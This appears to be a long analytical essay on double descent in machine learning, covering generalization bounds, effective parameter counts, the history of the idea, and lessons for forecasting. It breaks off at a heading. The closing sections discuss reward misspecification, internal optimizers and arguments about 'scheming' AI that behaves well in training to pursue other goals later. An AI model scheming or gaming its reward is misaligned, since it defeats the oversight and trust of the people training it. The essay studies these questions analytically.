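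Wilson's main theorem is the countable-hypothesis bound. For a single rule chosen before anyone sees the data, the chance that its test error exceeds its training error by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²). Now give every rule h in a countable family a weight P(h) in advance, so that the weights add up to at most 1, and allow rule h to violate its bound with probability δP(h). The chance of any violation is then at most δ. Setting e^(−2nε²) equal to δP(h) and solving for ε shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule satisfies

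test error ≤ training error + √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

The family can be any size, because the penalty depends on the weight of the rule that training returns. The weights P(h) are called a prior, but the theorem holds for any weights chosen independently of the data. A poor choice only makes the bound loose.

One natural choice gives more weight to rules with shorter descriptions. If a file of C bits is enough to store a trained network, then

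ln(1/P(h)) ≤ C ln 2 + 2 ln C

Take 50,000 training examples and 95% confidence. A network compressed to 1,000 bytes, or 8,000 bits, has a penalty of

√( (5,545 + 18 + 3) / 100,000 ) ≈ 0.24

so its test error exceeds its training error by at most about 24 percentage points. A network with 11 million weights, each stored as an uncompressed 32-bit number, takes up 352 million bits. The same formula gives a penalty of about 49, which is useless because no error rate exceeds 1. With ten classes, the penalty falls below the 90% error of random guessing only if the file is smaller than about 14,600 bytes. For 11 million weights, that is about one bit per hundred weights.

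PAC-Bayes bounds extend this theorem from single rules to distributions over rules. If many nearby settings of the weights work equally well, none has to be specified precisely, so the description is shorter. The penalty then depends on how far the distribution of good solutions, Q, departs from the prior, P, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This divergence replaces ln(1/P(h)) in the formula, and the other terms change slightly.

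Compression bounds differ between true and random labels, as Zhang and colleagues thought any good measure should. If a network fits 50,000 random labels from ten classes, someone with the network and the images can reconstruct all the labels. Random labels are almost always incompressible, so the network's file must contain at least about 50,000 × log₂ 10 ≈ 166,000 bits. This gives a penalty of at least 1.07. Since an error rate cannot exceed 1, the bound is uninformative, as it should be when there is nothing to learn.

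### How tight the compression bounds are

The theorem is useful for real networks only if they can be compressed far enough. An early paper, *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018), gave an informative bound for a compressed image classifier but described its bounds as "far from tight". Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues obtained much tighter ones in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022). They started from random weights and let training change these only along a small number of random directions. They then rounded the position along each direction to one of a few levels and compressed the result. For CIFAR-10, the best network used 3,500 directions and seven levels, and its description took up 1.2 kilobytes.

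| Dataset | Error from guessing | Bound with a prior fixed in advance | Bound with a prior trained on part of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 90% | 11.6% | 1.4% |
| FashionMNIST clothing | 90% | 32.8% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 58.2% | 16.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99% | 94.6% | 44.4% |
| ImageNet | 99.9% | 93.5% | 40.9% |

Wilson cites the 16.6% bound for CIFAR-10 as evidence that these bounds can be surprisingly tight. But to get it, Lotfi and colleagues first trained a network on 80% of the data in the ordinary way and centered the prior on the result. They got the best bound by making no further changes to the network, so the bound amounts to the network's error on the remaining 20% of the images plus a margin for chance. Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that such a bound does not explain why the network predicts well, because nearly all the learning happened before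 the theorem applied.

The more relevant figure for CIFAR-10 is therefore 58.2%, which is much better than guessing but far above the actual error of a good network. It also applies to a network that does not fit its training data exactly. By the simple formula above, 1.2 kilobytes accounts for about 26 percentage points of this, which suggests that the compressed network misclassified roughly a third of its training images. Zhang and Louis examined these bounds and found that the compressed network's training error was large and that the complexity term hardly changed with the size of the training set. They conclude that the bound may reflect how well the network was compressed more than why the original network predicts well.

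Even so, the bounds vary with some of the factors expected to affect generalization. Lotfi and colleagues found that convolutional networks compress better than fully connected ones on ordinary images, but lose this advantage when the pixels are shuffled. Networks with built-in rotational symmetry compress better on rotated digits. Full-batch and stochastic gradient descent gave nearly the same bounds, which suggests that randomness in training is not essential to good predictions. These comparisons support Wilson's view that simplicity is related to generalization.

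The evidence on whether bounds tighten as models grow is mixed. Wilson writes that recent bounds do, and argues that larger networks are more strongly biased toward compressible solutions. But when Lotfi and colleagues widened their convolutional network, its compressed size slowly increased and the bound got worse. The best bound came from a network with only slightly more parameters than training examples. Under selected conditions, their bound showed double descent. They suspect that larger networks might be more compressible with a better compression method, but their main results do not show this.

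Bounds for language models do improve with size. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) presents the first informative ones, for models with up to more than 800 million parameters. However, they hold only for heavily compressed versions of GPT-2 that write ungrammatical text, according to *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024). The 2024 paper counts each token as an example, whereas the earlier bounds counted each document. This makes the sample size n far larger and allows milder compression, and the paper reports informative bounds for models with up to 70 billion parameters. Since these language models do not come close to fitting their training data exactly, the results provide little evidence about the second fall in test error.

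Sterkenburg and colleagues raise a more basic objection to explanations of this kind. A solution with a short description in one language may have a long one in another. The theorem holds for every language, but the bound is small only if the solutions that fit the data happen to have short descriptions in the chosen language. Whether they do depends on the data and the training procedure, and the theorem does not establish it. They think calling the preferred solutions "simple" makes this assumption look like an application of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simpler explanations. In classical capacity theory, by contrast, a theorem links low capacity to a small gap for any source of data.

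Wilson seems right about the history. The countable-hypothesis bound was in a well-known textbook by 2014, and its basic idea is decades older. Anyone who had it in mind would have known that models from a huge family need not predict badly. But the bound doesn't show that trained neural networks compress well enough to benefit from it, which researchers had to discover by training and compressing them. Wilson also calls it an open question why larger networks appear to arrive at more compressible solutions, and answering it would be a large part of explaining the second fall.

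### Counting the parameters that matter

Another way to defend the classical account is to accept the U-shaped curve but dispute what is plotted on the horizontal axis. *A U-turn on Double Descent* reran Belkin's forest experiment, in which the axis switches from leaves to trees, and varied one quantity at a time. Test error followed a U or flattened out as the trees gained leaves, and only fell as the number of trees grew. Switching from leaves to trees at a different point moved the peak or removed it. Belkin and colleagues had also reported double descent for boosting, which adds small trees one after another to correct earlier errors. There too, the curve turned down where the experiment switched from adding boosting rounds to averaging several models.

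"A U-turn on Double Descent" makes a similar argument about random Fourier features. Past the threshold, the minimum-norm solution is the same as a least-squares fit on n combinations of the features, called principal components. Adding features then leaves the number of fitted coefficients at n but improves the components. The paper's experiments separated these two effects by using fewer than n components. Test error followed a U-shaped curve as the number of components grew, and it fell when features were added while the number of components stayed fixed. Alternating between adding components and adding features could produce several peaks.

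To put all these models on one axis, they count effective parameters. Many methods predict with a weighted sum of the training labels,

prediction at x = s₁(x)y₁ + s₂(x)y₂ + … + sₙ(x)yₙ

and the effective number of parameters is n times the average of s₁(x)² + … + sₙ(x)² over a set of inputs. For a method that averages the k nearest neighbors, this is n/k, so averaging five neighbors among 10,000 examples uses 2,000 effective parameters. For ordinary least squares, the count on the training inputs equals the number of features. On new inputs it can be very different, and the researchers argue that this is the count that matters for test error.

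In the earlier case with 100 examples and 1,000 equally useful features, the exact formulas for Gaussian features give this count on new inputs as 100p/(99 − p) for models with p ≤ 98 features and 10,000/(p − 101) for those with p ≥ 102.

| Features in the model | Effective parameters on new inputs | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 11.1 |
| 50 | 102 | 19.4 |
| 90 | 1,000 | 101 |
| 110 | 1,111 | 109 |
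| 200 | 101 | 17.3 |
| 1,000 | 11 | 9.1 |

By this count, the model with 1,000 features is no more complex than one with 10. When test error is plotted against effective parameters, the second fall nearly retraces the original rise. In the experiments, the same plot gave ordinary U-shaped curves for trees, boosting and random Fourier features.

The new axis does not explain every difference in error. The models with 10 and 1,000 features have the same effective count but different errors, because the larger one captures some signal that the smaller one misses. The researchers also found that adding features or trees lowered the whole curve as well as the effective count. The peak is still real in linear regression. People chose when to switch from leaves to trees in the forest experiment, but the switch in regression happens at n features because a matrix with n rows cannot have a rank above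 n. Anyone who adds features one by one and uses the minimum-norm solution will see the peak, whatever they plot on the axis. The argument does refute the assumption that the number of weights measures complexity on both sides of the threshold.

*A U-turn on Double Descent* does not cover deep networks. Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar (2024), in *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens*, extended the effective count to neural networks by following their training one step at a time. A small step changes a network's predictions almost linearly. With squared error, each change is therefore approximately a weighted sum of the training labels and the network's current predictions. Adding up these changes expresses the final prediction in terms of the labels, which is the form needed to compute the count. In a test on handwritten digits, this approximation was orders of magnitude more accurate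 than treating all of training as a single linear step.

The researchers then trained networks with one hidden layer to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10. As the networks widened, the effective count on the training images kept rising. On test images, both the effective count and the error fell once the networks were past the threshold. This is the best evidence that the account for linear models carries over to trained networks. But the networks were small, the training steps had to be small, and the calculation probably takes too much compute for very large models.

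Effective dimensionality, the count of sharply curved directions that Maddox and colleagues used for deep networks, is less successful as a general measure. It follows the second fall in test error in some models, but it cannot be the general explanation for it. Wilson shows a linear model with many weakly informative features in which the count falls along with test error. But *A U-turn on Double Descent* objects that in linear regression the count does not decrease past the threshold, and the worked case supports this. With 100 examples and 1,000 independent Gaussian features, the loss has 100 curved directions, and even the flattest has a curvature of about 470. With z = 1, each counts as almost exactly 1, so the total is just under 100. The total at the threshold is no higher, because some curvatures there are small, yet the test error there is infinite.

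### Certifying a network and forecasting a larger one

Compression bounds and effective parameters both help explain a network that already exists. A compression bound is a theorem that caps a network's test error, given its training error and compressed size. To forecast the test error of a network ten times larger, one would need the larger network's training error and compressed size, which are unknown until someone trains and compresses it. One could extrapolate both from smaller networks, but the theorem would not guarantee the resulting forecast.

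Such an extrapolation could easily mislead. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Lotfi and colleagues, the bound was best when parameters slightly outnumbered training examples and got worse as the number of parameters grew further. Anyone who used it to choose a network would have chosen one near the size that the older textbook advice suggests, although larger networks tend to have lower test error.

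Even for certifying a finished network, a held-out test set is usually better than a compression bound. With 10,000 test images not used in training, one can be 95% confident that the network's true error is at most about 1.2 percentage points above its measured error. Compression bounds are useful for explanation, because they connect good predictions to a property of the trained network that researchers can study.

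Zhang and Louis favor a bound based on the probability that a network with random weights would fit the training data. It can be estimated from a training set and an architecture, without training a network. On two-class versions of MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, the bound ranked the datasets correctly by difficulty and followed the fall in test error as training sets grew. A PAC-Bayes measure based on trained weights gave nearly the same values for all three datasets. But Zhang and Louis estimate the probability using Gaussian processes, which describe infinitely wide networks, so the estimate can't help predict the effect of widening a network. It also leaves out feature learning.

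Effective parameters come closer to a forecast in linear regression, where the weights s₁(x) to sₙ(x) depend only on the inputs, so one can calculate the count for any number of features before seeing any labels. In a neural network, these weights depend on the whole course of training. Jeffares and colleagues can compute the count on new images without their labels, which makes it useful for detecting benign overfitting, but they need the network's gradients from every training step.

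## What was known before 2019 and why it was overlooked

Physicists published an error curve with a peak and a second fall for linear models thirty years before Belkin and colleagues named double descent. From 1991 onward, people who trained neural networks reported that oversized networks worked without overfitting as expected, but the two groups had little contact.

### The peak in physics and pattern recognition

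*A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020) traces the curve to 1989. That year F. Vallet and two co-authors trained linear classifiers on artificial data using the pseudoinverse, which gives the minimum-norm solution once there are more weights than examples. They plotted test error against the number of training examples and found double descent. Nakkiran and colleagues later found the same kind of curve for transformers, where more data could make a model worse. Vallet's group also showed that regularization helped.

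Physicists who studied learning often plotted error against the ratio α = n/N, where n is the number of examples and N is the number of weights. Adding examples and removing weights both increase α. In 1990 Manfred Opper and three co-authors proved, for particular settings and in the limit of infinitely many weights, that the pseudoinverse solution improves as soon as α moves away from 1. Loog and colleagues call this the first theoretical result on double descent. Watkin and two co-authors also plotted the pseudoinverse's performance in a 1993 review of the physics of learning. *Homophily modulates double descent generalization in graph convolution networks* credits these physicists with the first observations of double descent, but adds that later researchers recognized the significance of those observations for modern machine learning.

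In 1991, Yann LeCun, Ido Kanter and Sara Solla calculated the spread of the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix for random inputs, because this spread determines how long a simple network takes to train. These eigenvalues are the squared singular values of the training inputs, up to a scale factor, and the smallest of them also control the height of the double descent peak.

In pattern recognition, Robert Duin and colleagues studied the same method under the name "pseudo-Fisher linear discriminant". In 1998 Marina Skurichina and Duin showed that when a model has as many features as examples, adding purely random features can improve it. According to the exact formula for Gaussian features, the expected test error is infinite with 100 examples, a noise variance of 0.1, and 100 features carrying a total signal of 10. Adding 100 features unrelated to the labels reduces the error to about 5.2.

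In 2000, Duin published curves of error against the number of features for real-world data. According to Loog and colleagues, these were the first of their kind and looked much like Belkin's. Duin also found no peak in error for the linear support vector machine, which chooses the boundary that leaves the widest gap between two classes. Physicists' calculations also showed no peak for a closely related classifier.

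Loog and colleagues object to Belkin's suggestion that earlier researchers had overlooked double descent. Belkin and colleagues credited four earlier works with observing the transition in neural networks, the oldest by Bös and Opper in 1997, but did not cite the earlier work on linear classifiers. Loog and colleagues accept that the 2019 paper went significantly further, pointing to its work on two-layer networks and random forests. The journal also printed a response, "Reply to Loog et al.: Looking beyond the peaking phenomenon" (2020). "Peaking" is a name for the effect in pattern recognition.

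Numerical analysts also knew both halves of the curve. In *Double Descent*, Trefethen (2026) fits polynomials of degree 0 to 100 to 51 equally spaced samples of tanh(10x), a smooth step. The error first falls and then climbs, exceeding ten million at degree 50, where the polynomial has just enough coefficients to pass through every point. The error falls again from degree 50 to 58 because the software returns a well-behaved solution from the infinitely many exact fits. The samples contain no noise, so the peak can occur simply because even the best polynomial does not match the step exactly.

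Trefethen dates the first half of this curve to 1901 and the second to the 1970s, when algorithms based on the singular value decomposition made it practical to choose among exact fits. He asks whether anyone put the two halves together before 2019. Vallet and Duin had done so for linear classifiers, but quite possibly no one had for polynomials, since textbook illustrations usually stop at or before the degree that fits every point.

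### Large networks that did not overfit

In a 1991 paper on hand-printed letters and digits, Gale Martin and James Pittman reported that oversized networks did well. They found "only marginal and inconsistent indications" that limiting a network's capacity improved its predictions. In *Overfitting in Neural Nets*, Caruana, Lawrence and Giles described the paper as the earliest such report they knew of. In 1995 the statistician Leo Breiman, who later developed random forests, listed as an open question why heavily parameterized neural networks do not overfit.

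Peter Bartlett offered a partial answer in work published in 1997 and 1998. Bartlett noted that networks often succeeded with far fewer training examples than weights, and proved a bound for classification that depends on the size of the weights instead of their number. As Caruana and colleagues summarize it, the number of examples needed to avoid overfitting grows as

A^(2l)

ignoring logarithmic factors, where A is a limit on the total size of the weights and l is the number of layers. For a two-layer network, doubling A multiplies the required number of examples by 16. Adding weights without increasing A costs almost nothing. More than twenty years later, Bartlett co-wrote the theorem on benign overfitting in linear regression.

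Caruana and colleagues tested oversized networks in 2000. They first fitted 21 noisy points on a sine curve. A polynomial of degree 20, which has 21 coefficients, overfitted badly. A network with 50 hidden units and 151 weights fitted the curve well, even without early stopping. They concluded that networks trained by gradient descent are biased toward smooth solutions. However, the comparison put the polynomial at a disadvantage, because it was exactly at the interpolation threshold, while the network had about seven times as many weights as points. Trefethen's example suggests that a suitably chosen polynomial of slightly higher degree would have done better.

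Caruana and colleagues also compared ordinary gradient descent with conjugate gradient, a faster method, on another curve. Conjugate gradient reached a lower training error but overfitted significantly, and it usually produced larger weights. This is early evidence that the optimizer affects which of the possible close fits training finds.

They then trained networks with 2 to 800 hidden units on seven problems, including pronouncing English text, modeling a robot arm and steering a vehicle. Each training set had only 100 to 1,000 examples, and the networks had about 500 to 100,000 parameters. With early stopping, networks that were too large did worse on only three of the seven problems, and the difference was so small that it took many runs to confirm. A network slightly too small usually performed worse than one far too large.

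To find out why, Caruana and colleagues compared the predictions of an 800-unit network during training with those of the best smaller networks. The large network's predictions were at first most similar to those of the best 10-unit network, then the best 25-unit network, then the best 50-unit network, and so on. Their explanation was that the weights start small and take many updates to grow, so training reaches simple functions before complex ones. A large network stopped early can therefore make much the same predictions as a smaller one.

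A similar puzzle arose for boosting. Neal describes experiments from 1999 in which test error did not rise with the number of rounds on roughly half of the datasets. In 2003 Peter Bühlmann and Bin Yu proved that, for one form of boosting, each round increases variance by an amount that shrinks exponentially. Variance therefore levels off, so adding rounds need not do much harm.

By 2014 the evidence about neural networks was more direct. Behnam Neyshabur, Ryota Tomioka and Nathan Srebro widened networks with one hidden layer on MNIST and CIFAR-10. According to Neal, test error fell and then leveled off without rising again. The three researchers argued that something in training, rather than the number of weights, must be limiting the networks' real capacity. Zhang and colleagues' random-label experiment followed two years later.

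### The experiments behind the belief about variance

Much of the belief that large networks suffer from high variance comes from Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992), in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*. They measured bias and variance for nearest-neighbor averaging, kernel regression and networks with one hidden layer. On handwritten digits, the first two methods gave clean textbook curves, but the networks did not.

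One of their network experiments used artificial data in which a sine curve divided a rectangle into two classes, with 100 points in each training set. When the classes were cleanly separated, a network with 15 hidden units did best. When they blurred the boundary by shifting each point at random before assigning its class, variance rose with width and a network with one hidden unit did best.

This result with blurred classes supports their claim, but only for small networks. A network with two inputs, 15 hidden units and one output has 61 weights. By the rule of one weight per target number, the threshold for 100 points would be about 25 hidden units. So the networks were probably all on the left side of the double descent curve, where variance should rise.

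The digit experiment went further. Geman and colleagues used images of 16 by 16 pixels and flipped each pixel with a probability of 20% to make the task harder. Each training set had 200 images and each network had ten outputs, which makes 2,000 target numbers. A network with H hidden units has

257H + 10(H + 1) = 267H + 10 weights

so the same rule puts the threshold at between seven and eight hidden units. Their largest network had 24 hidden units and 6,418 weights, more than three times the number of targets.

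Variance fell among the larger networks. Neal puts the decline at roughly the last two-thirds of the plot, which would mean from about eight hidden units onward. This is close to the expected threshold, although the match could be a coincidence. Geman and colleagues stopped training each width at the point where its total error was lowest, so the networks probably did not fit their training data exactly. The results for the widest network also come from only ten training sets instead of the usual 50.

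Geman and colleagues noticed the decline, which they called a "dip in variance", but still described the basic trend as "what we expect". They attributed the dip to convergence problems and perhaps to stopping training early. Neal objects that they kept a general claim about width when their own measurements went against it, and points out that variance also fell between about 7 and 15 hidden units on the cleanly separated artificial data. Neal is right about both experiments, but variance did rise on the artificial data with blurred classes, so the 1992 paper contained some support for the claim.

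Geman and colleagues came close to the modern explanation. They observed that when a polynomial has more coefficients than there are data points, many solutions fit, and which one is reached may depend critically on the algorithm and the starting point. They also suggested that incomplete training might limit the variance of large networks, and cited Martin and Pittman alongside their own complicated results on digits. They concluded more broadly that hard learning problems need carefully chosen biases built into the machine. That advice has held up much better than their claim about width, and fits the later emphasis on inductive bias.

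### Why the findings stayed apart

Belkin and colleagues give several reasons why researchers may have missed double descent. Classical statisticians usually worked with a small, fixed set of features, so they had no reason to plot error for models with far more features than examples. Those who used more flexible models almost always smoothed or regularized them, which hides the peak in test error. Experiments with random Fourier features could have revealed the peak, but people used these features to approximate kernel machines with less computation, and they save computation only when there are far fewer features than examples.

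Belkin and colleagues attribute the failure to notice double descent in neural networks to unreliable training of small networks, early stopping and the narrowness of the peak. The older experiments support the last two explanations. Both Geman and colleagues and Caruana and colleagues judged networks at their best stopping point. Caruana and colleagues did not use early stopping in their sine-curve experiment, but they reported only networks with 1, 2, 10 and 50 hidden units. A network with H hidden units had 3H + 1 weights, so the expected threshold for 21 points was at about seven hidden units, between the reported sizes of 2 and 10. For several of their other problems, they plotted sizes from 2 to 512, increasing fourfold each time, so a narrow peak could easily have fallen between two of them.

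These reasons explain why people who trained networks did not see the peak, but not why the people who had seen it in linear models attracted so little attention. That was probably partly because the research communities were divided. The same method was called the pseudoinverse solution in physics, the pseudo-Fisher linear discriminant in pattern recognition and minimum-norm regression elsewhere, so a search for one name would miss work under the others. But the division was incomplete, since Bös and Opper presented their 1997 paper at one of the main neural-network conferences, and Belkin and colleagues knew of the paper.

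The earlier findings also gave practitioners little reason to build larger models. Someone who saw the peak in a linear classifier could regularize, or switch to a support vector machine, which had no peak in Duin's experiments. The peak therefore looked like a defect of one method with a known remedy, and it did not suggest that a huge network without explicit regularization would predict well.

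Researchers could also explain the success of large networks without giving up the U-shaped curve. Caruana and colleagues found that early stopping makes an 800-unit network behave like a much smaller one, so its real complexity may still be near the bottom of the U. Neyshabur and colleagues likewise looked for a hidden limit on capacity. These explanations were reasonable, and later work on effective parameters supports a version of them. But they led researchers to look for a better measure of complexity, and nobody needed a second fall in test error to explain the results.

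Baldi, in *Deep Learning Over-Parameterization*, attributes the old rule against having more parameters than examples to centuries of experience with shallow models, chiefly linear and logistic regression. This probably explains where the rule came from, but not why it lasted, because Vallet, Opper and Duin had found exceptions to it in linear models. The rule made sense for methods that require a unique solution, and too few people asked what happens when many solutions fit the data and the algorithm selects one.

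### What could have been derived earlier

By 1990, theorists had derived the peak and the second fall for linear models, at least in the limit of infinitely many weights. They could have done so earlier. Roger Penrose described the minimum-norm solution in a 1956 paper, and the exact formula that Belkin, Hsu and Xu published for Gaussian features relies mainly on a standard result in classical statistics. Theorists could have derived that formula without computer experiments or neural networks if they had thought the case of more features than examples was worth calculating.

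Part of the explanation for the second descent was also available by the late 1990s. Bartlett had shown that a network with many weights can still generalize well if the weights are small, and simple algebra shows that adding features past the threshold cannot increase the smallest weight norm needed for an exact fit. Together these results suggest that a larger model could be simpler when complexity is measured by the size of the weights. But they would not have predicted double descent, because Bartlett's result only sets an upper limit on error. Belkin and colleagues also note that this family of results applies to classification but not regression, and does not predict the second descent.

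The 2019 claims about trained networks needed experiments. In linear theory, the second minimum can be higher or lower than the first, so only measurements on real data could establish which is typical. Linear theory also could not establish that gradient descent would find good exact fits in a deep network, or that the peak would move with label noise and data augmentation. Testing these claims meant training many networks at closely spaced widths for far longer than usual. In 1992, training networks took so much computation that Geman and colleagues used half as many training sets for them as for their other methods, with 200 digits in each set.

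## What the surprise implies for forecasts about larger networks

People used the U-shaped curve to predict how networks that nobody had trained yet would perform, and those predictions failed. Writers on AI have since drawn several lessons from this failure. One is that larger systems will keep surprising people. Others concern the goals that training will give to advanced systems, and writers have used the success of large networks to argue for both more and less worry about those goals.

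### Whether to expect more surprises

The simplest lesson is that because accepted theory misjudged large networks once, people should expect to misjudge still larger ones. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, argued this more generally in a 2022 essay, drawing on the physicist Philip Anderson's idea that a change in quantity can produce a change in kind. For example, uranium sustains a nuclear chain reaction only when enough of it is packed densely together.

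Steinhardt gives four main examples from AI:

- Cheap storage made it practical for machines to learn from data.
- Faster hardware let deep networks overtake simpler methods.
- GPT-2 and GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples in their input, although nobody had trained them to. On one translation test, GPT-3's score rose from 5 to 25 between 100 million and 400 million parameters.
- In "grokking", small networks fitted their training data perfectly after 1,000 steps, with test accuracy near zero. Test accuracy rose only after about 100,000 steps and was nearly perfect by a million.

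Steinhardt dates earlier breaks in trends to about 1995, 2015, 2020 and 2021, and concludes that such breaks will become more frequent. On this view, researchers who only extrapolate trends will keep missing what comes next, so they should give conceptual arguments and thought experiments about as much weight as measurements.

Double descent is not one of the four, or on the essay's list of further possible examples, which includes the sudden appearance of chess concepts in AlphaZero and of arithmetic in language models. When a reader suggested that grokking and double descent were basically the same thing, Steinhardt replied that they might be connected but that he saw no way to show it.

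Double descent supports Steinhardt's argument in one respect. Anyone who measured test error only on the rising side of the peak and extended the trend would have been badly wrong about larger models. But the textbook rule against large models came mostly from theory, and measurements of large networks had contradicted it since 1991. Someone who trusted those measurements over the theory would have forecast better, so the episode is a poor argument for relying less on measurement.

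The inductive argument also has a sampling problem. People remember the trends that broke and forget the ones that held, and we can't estimate how often trends break from four remembered cases without also counting the trends that continued. Steinhardt concedes in a footnote that the list probably suffers from selection and recency effects, but expects the point to hold for a more careful list and offers to bet on it. Recency effects alone could explain why the dates of the breaks cluster toward the end. The claim that breaks are becoming more frequent is itself an extrapolation from only four points.

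In a companion essay, Steinhardt describes findings that held up across such changes. Researchers discovered in 2013 that tiny, deliberate changes to an image can fool a neural network, and as far as Steinhardt knew in 2022, this was still true of every neural network. The finding that pretrained networks need fewer examples to learn a new task also held as models grew. Loss has mostly kept falling too, as scaling laws predicted. It is useful to ask which findings will carry over to larger systems, but we cannot answer that from a general expectation of surprise.

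### The direction of the error

The textbook rule underestimated how well large networks would perform, and later skeptics of language models made the same mistake. Gwern, a writer who followed these models closely, recalls that many people expected GPT-3's huge increase in size to bring diminishing or even negative returns. The benefits continued as OpenAI had forecast, which surprised most people, including Gwern. Carlini admits in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* to having been very wrong five years earlier about what language models would become.

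If anything, these cases suggest that larger networks tend to do better at the task they are trained on than skeptics expect. Not all experts were surprised, since some of the people who trained large networks, both in the early 1990s and at OpenAI in 2020, had guessed correctly.

An agent can get better at its training objective while getting worse at what its designers want. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built four environments in which an agent's reward did not quite match its designers' goal. They then made the agents more capable by changing model size, training length, action precision and observation noise. More capable agents often earned more of the specified reward and less of the true reward. In some cases, the agent's behavior changed qualitatively at a certain level of capability, and the true reward dropped sharply.

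A plot of the written reward alone would have shown improvement in these environments. The optimistic expectation also fails for diffusion models, since large ones trained to an exact fit reproduce their training images. So the history of double descent does not justify making forecasts more optimistic in general either.

Double descent supports a narrow lesson about extrapolation. The rule against large models had worked for methods with a unique solution and fewer parameters than examples, and it failed when people applied it outside those conditions. Forecasters should therefore be less confident in any rule, optimistic or pessimistic, when they apply it to systems outside the range where it has been tested.

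### Whether larger models are simpler

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, drew a more specific conclusion. He wrote about "Deep Double Descent" the day it appeared in 2019, then wrote a second post after Rohin Shah asked why double descent mattered so much.

The influence of a Bayesian prior fades as data accumulate, and some people had inferred from this that a training procedure's inductive biases would stop mattering as models and datasets grew. Hubinger thinks double descent refutes this. Past the interpolation threshold, every model fits the training data exactly, so any further improvement must come from which exact fits the training procedure prefers. If it roughly prefers simpler ones, larger models that fit the data exactly are simpler than smaller models that do.

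Hubinger calls a model simpler if its essential content, without the noise in its weights, has a shorter description. A larger model might be simpler in this sense despite having more parameters.

The safety concern is that training might produce a network containing an optimizer, a process that searches for actions that score well on its own objective. An optimizer is compact because one search procedure can replace many separate rules, so a stronger preference for simplicity would make internal optimizers more likely. It could also favor an objective that is simpler than the one the designers intended but leads to the same behavior in training.

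Shah first objected to the explanation of the peak, arguing that regularization acts throughout training and at every model size, so if it favors good solutions past the threshold, it should also favor them at the threshold. Hubinger answered that training can reach very few exact fits at the threshold, so its biases have little effect on which one it finds. He said that training mostly lowers the loss, and that its biases only determine which solution it reaches among those with equal loss. Shah was not persuaded, because a penalty on large weights is part of the loss from the first step and so affects more than the choice between equal solutions.

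In linear regression, Hubinger is right about the minimum-norm rule, for which only one exact fit exists at the threshold, and Shah is right about a well-chosen ridge penalty, which acts at every model size and removes the peak.

Shah also doubted that this account could explain a peak over training time, because the network would have to memorize the noise in a harmful way and then, with more training, in a harmless way. Hubinger replied that longer training lets the network reach more solutions. Later work found that different parts of a network learn at different speeds, which explains at least some of these peaks without the network having to memorize anything twice.

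Shah also objected that powerful AI systems would have so much data that they would be far from fitting it exactly, as was already true of the largest GPT-2 model. It would then hardly matter whether larger models are simpler past the threshold. Shah added that the case for internal optimizers should not depend on double descent, because human brains are also "underparameterized" in this sense and people clearly pursue goals.

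Hubinger limited the claim to models with zero training error and, when a reader questioned it, to comparisons on a fixed dataset. But Hubinger argued that inductive biases also matter before the threshold, especially when training is too short for the data to move the model far from its starting point.

Shah's prediction has been right about most language models. It may hold less well if developers run short of text and have to train on the same text repeatedly. When Kim and colleagues studied that case, larger models kept improving only with unusually strong weight decay, which biases training toward small weights.

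The weakest step in the argument is from double descent to internal optimizers, because it uses "simple" in two senses. An internal optimizer is supposed to be simple in the sense of having a short description, but the best evidence about the second fall in test error concerns smoothness and small weights. The evidence on description length is mixed. A commenter on Hubinger's second post pointed out that a smooth function need not have a short description. Penalizing large weights, for example, makes a model smoother without shortening its description. Storing the weights with fewer digits does shorten it, but does not make the model smoother.

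Another commenter questioned whether a neural network can represent search compactly. A computer program can store one step of a search and repeat it, but in an ordinary layered network each repetition needs its own weights. This objection is weaker for language models that write out their reasoning, since they take their own output as input and apply the same weights again.

Hubinger's premise that inductive biases keep shaping a model after it fits its data is well supported. The conclusion that larger models are more likely to contain optimizers needs evidence about description length and how networks implement search, which the double descent curve does not provide.

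### Counting possible solutions

The success of large networks has also been used to argue against worrying about AI. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) responds to a counting argument, from a report by the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith, about the risk of "scheming", in which an AI behaves well during training in order to pursue another goal later. A model that is not a schemer needs fairly specific goals to earn a high reward, while a schemer could have almost any long-term goal and would still behave well as a strategy. On this argument, there are therefore "more" possible schemers than non-schemers, so other things equal, we should expect training to produce one.

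Belrose and Pope answer with a parody. A network that predicts well must give specific outputs on new inputs, while a network that overfits can give almost any output. Overfitted networks therefore outnumber networks that predict well, so we should expect training to produce an overfitted one.

They apply the parody to an experiment in which a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums. The number of functions that get all the training examples right has more than 430 million digits. A function drawn at random from these would have a 1 in 19,999 chance of getting each new problem right. The trained network still generalized to new problems.

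Networks generalize well even though they can also represent solutions that fit the training data and fail on new data. Tom Goldstein and colleagues found such solutions by adding a term to the training loss that rewarded failure on held-out data. The resulting networks had nearly perfect training accuracy but test accuracy below 53%, where guessing gives 50%. Ordinary training found a solution with 98.5% test accuracy, and many of the bad solutions lay close to the path it took.

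Double descent makes the same point in linear regression, where the minimum-norm solution gets better as the number of exact fits goes from one to infinitely many. The number of possible solutions therefore does not determine the quality of the one that training returns. (Belrose and Pope go too far when they say that wider networks never generalize worse. They limit this claim to one way of scaling the initial weights and step sizes, but under other settings experiments have found both the peak and a final rise in error when labels are very noisy.)

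They trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when there is no reason to favor any. They conclude that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. TurnTrout, whose memo grew out of a draft of their essay, also rejects the prominent counting arguments and worries that people are basing policy proposals on unsound reasoning.

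### Replies to the parody

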